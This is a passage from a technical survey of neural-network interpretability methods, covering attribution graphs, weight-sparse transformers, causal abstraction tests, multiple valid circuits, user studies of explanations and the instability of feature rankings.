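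To keep the number of paths through attention heads manageable in this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break up the model's internal vector at every layer. This makes attributions through feed-forward layers nonlinear, and so less reliable away from the prompt. Listing the pairs for one position also doesn't explain why a head ignored the other positions.

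Error nodes remain common. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for a transcoder that shares one limit on active features across all layers, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a version with a fixed limit in each layer. By the replacement score, the stricter of the two, error nodes still supply more than a third of the influence. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because they come from a different set of prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in feature circuits built with autoencoders. The circuits small enough to interpret scored only 0.21 on a measure of how much of the model's performance they preserve by themselves, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

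### How features get their names

A feature's name, such as "Texas", is an interpretation that researchers add after training. They usually base it on the texts where the feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Features near the input often respond to one word, and features near the output often promote one word, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from names suggested by a language model, but found names written by people more reliable.

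Addition shows how such names can mislead, because researchers can check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues had named one feature "sum ends in 5" after reading example texts, but it was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 43.

The feature's real role also makes sense because such features apply a threshold to a weighted sum of their inputs. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or for the same reason. The model needs an intermediate step, and the feature for 6 and 9 is part of it. In a less orderly domain, such as refusing harmful requests, there is no complete table to check a feature's name against.

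A feature's name can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature therefore covers only some of the contexts its name suggests. Grouping these features hides the problem in the diagram but doesn't identify how they differ.

Naming features by hand is also slow. The essay *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that annotation for a first experiment took several days, and proposes running related prompts and comparing which features respond to each. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes an automatic method that also uses the output tokens a feature promotes, which makes it better at naming "say X" features. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests looking further downstream, since a feature's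 later connections predict whether changing it will affect the model's behaviour.

### Rules in place of example texts

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive explicit rules from the weights instead of naming features from examples. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small. For each resulting feature, they looked for pairs of input features, one at an earlier position and one at the current position, and calculated two scores. The attention score measures how strongly the current position attends to the earlier one, and the value score measures whether the earlier feature then raises or lowers the output feature. The combinations give three kinds of rule:

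- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one pattern follows another at any distance, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature, as "[Montreal] … speaks" does for English.
- A counting rule activates the feature only if a word occurs often enough, or more often than another.

Absence rules are hard to find from examples, because the texts on which a feature is most active rarely contain the thing that suppresses it. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws attention away and lowers the activation. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a "web address" feature and miss the exception. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding such distracting words to the start of texts. The more copies they added,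 the lower the activation fell. The paper's figures for the share of features with a distractor vary from over a quarter to a majority.

They found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though that is a long list for each one, and later layers need more rules and fit less well. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts with the highest activation from 100 with none. It left out the weak activations in between, where a feature's meaning is often least clear. Unlike an attribution graph, however, the rules hold across prompts and explain where the head attends instead of taking it as given.

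### Transformers trained with few connections

Attribution graphs are large partly because ordinary training leaves nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could read from and write to only a few places.

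They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every node (a single unit or channel). Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation. They then used a training procedure to search for the fewest nodes that could still solve the task to a set standard. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

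The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit in the first layer is positive on both single and double opening marks, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The nodes are the model's own components, and the circuit has no error nodes.

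A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a detector for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list as if it were flat, because the average falls as the list grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, which is below the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Few explanations in this field have predicted a failure that researchers then confirmed in a different model.

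Larger circuits were harder to interpret. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its units and channels have, while the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides further evidence that sparsity helps, finding that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

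The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best models. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in a form the bridge can translate, but it may still process that information through a much larger circuit.

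## Testing whether a symbolic account matches the computation

Researchers have mostly judged extracted trees, automata, equations and programs by fidelity, as with the 90% agreement required of the decompiled programs. If an account and a network agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way. That bound doesn't apply to inputs drawn differently, such as the long strings on which the parity networks failed. Nor does matching the network's answers establish that the account describes the steps that lead to them.

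A surrogate with high fidelity to a network can also miss what makes the network accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to regression networks. Some surrogates closely matched the network's outputs but predicted the data less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates left out the small part of the network's behaviour that gave it its predictive advantage.

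To test whether a network follows the steps in a symbolic account, researchers have to change values inside the network. Interventions on attribution graphs change groups of features on one prompt. A method based on causal abstraction tests every variable in an account this way, over many inputs.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system correctly captures the causes and effects in a more detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a test. The researcher writes the symbolic account as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one, and chooses a part of the network that might hold each variable's value. The researcher then copies the values of these parts from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts.

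Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Under the symbolic account, the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activations at L, and substitutes them at L in a run on (1, 2, 3), which would otherwise output 6. If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds the sum of all three numbers and the network outputs that sum, the result would be 15.

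This kind of copying is an interchange intervention. The run that receives the value is the base, and the run that supplies it is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions in which the network's output matches the account's:

IIA = P[ N(b, with L taken from s) = A(b, with V taken from s) ]

Here N is the network, A is the account, V is the variable aligned with L, and b and s are the base and source inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to how often the network and the account give the same output for the same input. Fidelity is therefore the special case of IIA in which the copying changes nothing.

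Other methods reveal less about L. A linear probe might recover x + y from L even if the rest of the network doesn't use that sum. An attribution method would give L a single score, which wouldn't show what L represents or what the network combines it with.

The 2021 paper applied the test to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences combined "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT was right on 88% of the hardest test examples, and a recurrent network on 46%. The interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed a tree-shaped logical procedure and that the recurrent one did not. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the same interventions to train a network to match an account chosen in advance.

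### Three accounts of one hidden unit

In the exclusive-or network, the first hidden unit h1 is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). Three accounts of this unit all give the right output on the four inputs:

- h1 stores the sum of the inputs, and the network subtracts 2 if both inputs are on.
- h1 stores whether either input is on, and the network outputs 1 if that is so and the inputs are not both on.
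- h1 stores the answer, because it equals 1 exactly when the answer is "yes", and the network passes this answer on.

In the base run, on (1, 0), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. If h1 is then set to 2, its value in the run on (1, 1), the output becomes 2 − 2·0 = 2, since h2 is still 0. The "sum" account predicts this. The "either" account predicts that the output stays at 1, because at least one input is on in both runs. The "answer" account predicts 0, because the answer at (1, 1) is "no".

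With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 such interventions on h1:

| What h1 stores | Correct predictions of the output number | Correct predictions of "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the inputs | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| whether either input is on | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| the answer | 10 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The "either" account has an IIA of 62.5% for the output number but 100% for the yes-or-no answer, because h1 values of 1 and 2 always lead to the same answer, which is "yes" if h2 is 0 and "no" if h2 is 1. An IIA figure therefore means little unless we know which output the researcher compared. The first two accounts both explain the answer, but only the "sum" account explains the number.

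The "answer" account fails both ways. Someone who only observed h1 on the four inputs would have found no fault with it.

### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own unit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two units that store x1 and x2 in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees, so that one holds about 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2 and the other 0.94·x2 − 0.34·x1. Copying either unit's value changes both variables. If the researcher first rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each variable has its own coordinate and can be copied separately.

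The function that changes the coordinates is an alignment map, φ. It must be invertible, so that the altered values can go back into the network:

new state = φ⁻¹( φ(base state), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(source state) )

Distributed alignment search finds the map φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after each exchange match the account's predictions as closely as possible.

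One test case is a psychology task in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural account is that the network compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how researchers failed to find these intermediate results in any group of units in a trained network, but found them after rotating the hidden layer.

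The search trains the map to make the account succeed, so a high IIA may partly reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does.

### Many valid accounts of one small network

Several accounts can pass the same test even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list the possible explanations and check each one.

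They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's units and connections on its own, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to align them with the network's units with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

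As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

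These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The same algorithm in different units counts as two explanations, and two circuits count as different even if one merely has an extra connection, so many of the 45,543 readings must be close variants. The perfect alignments for two separate algorithms are harder to dismiss, because those explanations describe different steps in the computation.

The search also limited each variable to two values, 0 and 1. In the exclusive-or network used here, such a search could find "either input is on" but not "the sum of the inputs", which is the more precise account of h1.

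### Maps that fit any algorithm

The interchange test can't rule out any algorithm for a task if the alignment map can be any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, every such algorithm then fits every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

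This works because, if every input has its own pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that pattern and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After the exchange, the map can output a pattern that makes the network produce the predicted output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to produce distinct patterns and respond to them.

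Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". In the account they tested, the model stores the order of the names in one variable and uses it to choose between them. With a neural network as the alignment map, IIA reached 100% on Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

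A check of ordinary outputs would have exposed this case. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the exchange changes nothing, and a random model still gives a random answer. Fidelity is therefore still necessary, though not sufficient. It doesn't help choose between two algorithms that both give the right answers, which is the situation the theorem covers.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues tested a poor account of the pairs task, in which the network copies the first object and works out everything else in one step. IIA stayed near 50% even with their non-linear map, which they attribute to the map's limited size.

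### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. In the sentence-completion experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. This seems to favor linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring them for that reason. Some networks also store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it.

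Linear maps can also produce false positives, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows with a thought experiment. Suppose one direction in a language model's activations controls the next verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values "are". Suppose we also add a unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

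The state after "The man next to the counter" might be (−1, −0.5), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is verb number, and the state after "The woman next to the counter" might be (1, −0.5). The model continues both with "is". Suppose we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and copy the one that runs diagonally between the gender and number directions from the "woman" run into the "man" run. The state moves to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". This makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose a singular or plural verb, although the gender unit has no effect.

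Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found one for gender and verb number in the language model Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. No one would seriously propose an account linking the two, and the model's ordinary outputs already contradict it.

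A second case is more worrying because the account is plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens. To test whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same, one can copy the "carry" variable from its run on 18 + 11, which has no carry, into its run on 27 + 64. If the account is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map did.

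Further tests suggested that the model doesn't use this feature to add. Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though this small drop is not conclusive because language models sometimes compensate for deleted components. The researchers also connected the same "carry" direction to changes in the answer other than 10.

Plotting the model's output across the two dimensions also helped distinguish the parasite features from features that the model uses. When the model uses a feature, such as the subject's number in ordinary verb agreement, the unaltered prompts already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs. For the parasite features, the prompts separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. Sutter and colleagues also prove that parasite features can occur when the map is a pure rotation, though under stricter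 conditions. Restricting the map therefore makes false positives less likely but does not rule them out.

### Requiring success on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new kinds of input. In the sentence-completion experiment, Sutter and colleagues found that the same kind of map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names but had a low IIA when the names had not appeared in training. New examples are therefore a weak test unless they differ from the training examples in some way that the account treats as irrelevant.

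Geiger, Harding and Icard make this requirement central to their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that passes the interchange test under some map, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do in untested situations. For example, if a network compares pairs by the algorithm described above, it should still succeed when the objects are arrows instead of faces, provided it can tell the arrows apart. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on such variants, for instance when prices appeared in a different currency.

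This reply doesn't specify which maps to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task, so a researcher can't apply the same rule everywhere.

The range of inputs matters even without a flexible map. The essay *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs whose output depends only on x1. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. An account in which x2 is the cause then passes every interchange test. On (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the model outputs 1. The essay argues that the account had the wrong cause from the start and that the new input only revealed the mistake. In the comments, one reader suggests limiting the account to inputs where x1 = x2. This would prevent the wrong prediction but wouldn't correct the claim about the cause.

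### Short accounts and multiple accounts

Another way to choose is to prefer the shortest account that passes. Geiger, Harding and Icard support this on the grounds that people look for compact, general algorithms, and there is evidence that networks which generalise well tend to learn them too. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. In the exclusive-or network, for example, "either input is on" and "the sum of the inputs" are about equally short.

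Researchers can also accept several accounts. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, as long as researchers state which purpose it serves. An engineer who needs only the exclusive-or network's yes-or-no answers can use the "either" account, but needs the "sum" account if the network's output feeds into another calculation.

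This approach works only while the accounts agree on whatever the user cares about. Two accounts that match on every test so far may imply different repairs, and then someone has to find an intervention for which they predict different results.

### Different circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation only because their networks were tiny. Several papers from 2026 examine whether circuits in language models have the same problem.

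*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with model size that some very different sets must produce almost the same output vector. If the model's top answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, these sets also give the same prediction.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be compatible with the theorem, although a larger margin leaves room for more alternatives and so might be expected to make them more common. The theorem concerns sets of connections across a whole model, while the experiment concerned subsets of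 one group of neurons.

The choice of examples and methods also affects which circuit an analyst finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Analysts therefore can't always treat different circuits as equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism.

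Different circuits can sometimes implement the same program, as in the ten letter-counting transformers, which shared one program but had seven different graphs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result for networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but the details of their internal representations varied with the random starting weights. Interpreting a collection of different circuits therefore requires a way to decide when two of them amount to the same explanation.

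### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the "sum" and "either" accounts are not equivalent, even though both explain the yes-or-no answers of the exclusive-or network. A different network with a unit that is 1 whenever at least one input is on would implement the "either" account but not the "sum" account, because the unit would have the same value for one input as for two.

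No one can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Given two models, they make a variant of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each model's internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. Two sets of representations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other with little error. After n rounds, with s counting how often the answer is "yes", the score is:

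congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |

Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to s. If the models work differently, each is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they share an interpretation, each should be equally close to both on average, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1.

Sun and Toneva measured congruity between transformers built from their six list-checking programs. Transformers that implemented the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. The score can therefore also indicate partial similarity. On the sentence-completion task with names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

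They also compared two tasks within GPT-2: identifying a word's part of speech and ordinary text prediction. Over all tokens, the congruity between the two tasks was 0.48. It was significantly higher when GPT-2 predicted a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend more on grammar than on meaning.

The method requires a circuit for each model, because the researcher has to know which components to leave alone. If a model has several valid circuits for a task, the choice of circuit could affect the variants and therefore the score. The method also compares representations only through linear transformations, so two models that store the same variables could score as different if their representations are related non-linearly.

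All of these tests need access to a model's activations, which the developers of many leading models don't provide. Researchers sometimes study an open model in place of a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes between agreement in the two models' predictions, in their attribution scores and in their mechanisms. Outsiders can measure agreement in predictions and attribution scores through a public interface, but comparing mechanisms requires access to the internals of both models, which only the closed model's developer can grant for that model.

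## Symbolic explanations and attribution scores compared

Interchange tests can show that an explanation fits a network, but not that people can read it or that it is practical to produce. Symbolic explanations and attribution scores differ in both respects, and in how much they change when someone retrains the network or repeats the extraction.

### What people learn from trees, weights and heatmaps

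Researchers often measure understanding by forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used this test to compare trees with feature weights. Its 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms, each described by six features. One group learned from a decision tree of depth two or three, another learned from the weights of a linear surrogate, and a third saw both. In the surrogate, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same contributions for the surrogate's linear score.

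On the mushroom data, participants who could see the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. On the wine data, participants who had to remember the explanation did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%), although the tree group reached 74.8% with the tree in view. Guessing would give 50%, and following either explanation perfectly would give 90%, because the researchers chose examples on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. They suggest that the tree did well on the mushroom data because those data are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

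Participants also tried to change one feature so that the network's answer would flip. On the wines, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The tree's lower success rate is surprising, since a tree shows which threshold to cross. However, crossing that threshold changes the surrogate's answer, and the network's answer may change somewhere else. The 90% agreement between the two held only for the original examples. On the mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

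These figures leave out the recruits who had the most trouble, because the researchers excluded another 300, nearly half of the total, for failing simple comprehension questions. Earlier comparisons, which Rawshan and colleagues review, also give conflicting results on whether rules or weights help more.

The most controlled evidence on heatmaps comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted stretch and predicted which of two classes an AI would choose. The researchers had invented the classifier, whose choice depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, so they could shift the highlighting away from that stretch by a chosen amount. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted 69.0% of the test cases correctly when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when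 it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, and 54.4% when it overlapped by 70%. Guessing would again give 50%.

The average of 69.0% combines participants who predicted very well with others who stayed near chance. Even with fully correct highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could say that the AI was using peaks and valleys. The heatmap highlighted regions of the input, but participants had to work out for themselves what mattered in those regions. A written rule could have told them in one sentence, though the study did not test one. Baer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Colin and colleagues asked people to predict image classifiers' outputs after learning from saliency maps. It found no clear link between how well the maps scored on computed measures of correctness and how well people predicted.

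Trees get harder to use as they grow. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 respondents, mostly computer science students and researchers, questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with their ratings of a tree's difficulty. Their speed, however, depended most on how deep in the tree they had to read to answer. A large tree may therefore still explain one decision well if the path is short. Questions about the tree as a whole were harder. When respondents had to discover something new about unusual cases, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. The study did not test trees with hundreds of leaves, but its results suggest that the exact trees of even modest networks would be very hard to understand.

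The best format depends on the task. Piltaver and colleagues report that business students in a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes other experiments in which trees worked better than a hierarchical table for following conditional logic, and structured text worked better than both trees and tables for finding particular conditions. It also cites a finding that people interpret separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than a chain of if-then-else rules, where each rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

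Stan and colleagues conclude from their 273 studies of symbolic methods that few experiments have used human subjects. The claim that symbolic explanations are easier to understand therefore rests mostly on small trees and rule sets. The studies here did not ask people to predict a network's behavior from an extracted automaton, a program or an attribution graph.

### Cost and reach

Computing a gradient requires one backward pass, which takes about twice as long as running the network. Symbolic methods need anything from a few queries to days of computation. The table gives figures from experiments in earlier sections.

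| Method | Work required | One of the larger cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and Integrated Gradients | 1 to 300 backward passes per decision | language models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Fitted decision tree | a query for every synthetic input, once per network | networks for small medical, voting and DNA problems |
| Sufficient reason | solver calls for individual features, about 74 minutes per image | digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units |
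| Automaton | queries, for less than two seconds to more than a day | 7-billion-parameter language model, on simple artificial languages |
| Equation | one formula search per output | single layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after compression |
| Program | a training run that removes connections | transformers with four layers |
| Attribution graph | training a transcoder, then backward passes for each prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

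The gap in computing time is widest for explanations of a single decision. If a backward pass through the digit classifier takes ten milliseconds, which is generous for such a small network, Integrated Gradients with 300 steps takes three seconds, and the solver takes about 1,500 times as long. Some attribution methods are also slow. Exact Shapley values for 30 features require the output for about a billion sets of features.

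A global explanation also has to be computed only once, so extracting one small tree may take less computation than calculating attribution scores for each of millions of decisions.

The largest models in the table are similar in size for the two families, but the gradient applies to any output of a language model, while each automaton described a model's behaviour on only one artificial language, and the formulas recovered only a small part of what a layer contributes. Attribution graphs come closest to general use, though they depend on attribution for their edges. Gradients, programs and attribution graphs require the network's weights, while LIME, SHAP, fitted trees and L* can work from outputs alone.

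Symbolic explanations and attribution scores both work poorly on pixels and pieces of words. A rule about one pixel is meaningless to a reader, so symbolic methods need larger units. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits local trees to the image classifier Inception v3 using features that are either present or absent, such as image segments. With no limit on depth, the trees matched the network on every combination of these features, but only because a tree could give each combination its own leaf, which for ten segments means up to 1,024 leaves.

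Attribution methods can at least display their scores on the image or text, but scoring each token separately can hide important relationships between tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. Separate scores for the two occurrences don't show that the match between them supports the verdict. Methods that score pairs of tokens can show this, but a text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs.

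### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

People often use attribution to rank features by importance, but the ranking can change when the same model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the importance scores of the model it describes, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom of Integrated Gradients.

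The proof is short. Let φj(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. If features j and k carry nearly the same information, training can rely on either one, so there are models f and f′ with

φj(f) > φk(f) and φk(f′) > φj(f′)

A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for f′. But f′ relies more on k, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. The same argument works if k comes first.

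The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often this happens. They trained 20 models on each dataset with different random seeds and ranked the features by their average SHAP scores. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features appeared in each of its two possible orders in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of this difference is expected, because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair was enough for a dataset to be counted.

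The survey used boosted decision trees, not neural networks. In a separate test on breast cancer data, the researchers trained 20 small neural networks and found that 380 of 435 feature pairs (87%) were unstable by the same 10% threshold. When they kept one network and repeated only the SHAP estimate with different background samples, 47 pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining.

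Correlation between features does not by itself make a ranking unstable. In a set of real loan data, some features had correlations as high as 0.86, but no ranking changed, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants.

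The proposed remedy for this instability is to average the scores over at least 25 models and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. The average describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on, but a rejected applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision. If that model relies on salary and a retrained one would rely on bonuses, the explanations of the two models should differ. Instability is mainly a problem for people who use one model's ranking to draw conclusions about the world, such as which measurements indicate cancer.

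### Trees that change without retraining

The same argument applies to a decision tree, which has to test one of two interchangeable features first. A tree for exclusive-or can start with x1 or x2, and the two versions are equally good. A reader who assumes the first test is the most important will draw a different conclusion from each version. TREPAN's m-of-n tests remove this choice by treating both inputs alike.

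Fitted trees can also change while the network stays the same. The learner chooses its tests using synthetic inputs, and another random draw may favour a different test near the root, which changes everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, therefore keep adding synthetic inputs at each node until a new sample would very probably lead to the same test. They measure the lead of the best test over a rival by a score z, the size of the lead relative to its random variation. If n inputs give a score of z and the chosen level of confidence requires z*, the estimated number of inputs needed is

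n′ = n · (z* / z)²

With z = 0.5 and z* = 1.645, for example, the node needs about 11 times as many inputs. If two tests are exactly tied, as x1 and x2 are at the root of the exclusive-or tree, no number of inputs is enough to separate them. Zhou and colleagues then stop at a fixed limit and use whichever test is ahead.

This procedure doesn't always produce a stable tree. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated it 100 times on breast cancer data with trees of depth three and did not get a stable structure. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) instead trains the network with a penalty that favours networks a small tree can imitate. With a strong penalty, seven of ten independently trained networks gave trees with the same structure, and the other three were similar. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

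Other symbolic structures are more stable. Every regular language has only one smallest DFA, apart from state names, so two correct extractions must reduce to the same machine. Programs can be stable too, as with the ten letter-counting transformers, but repeated searches for an equation can return different formulas. Local attributions also vary when they depend on random samples or the training run. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that the words LIME chose as important for text classifiers varied with the training seed.

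Symbolic explanations therefore don't avoid instability. A user of a fitted tree should extract it several times and rely only on the parts that recur, just as a user of SHAP should retrain the model before drawing conclusions about the data.

### Which inputs mattered, and how the network combines them

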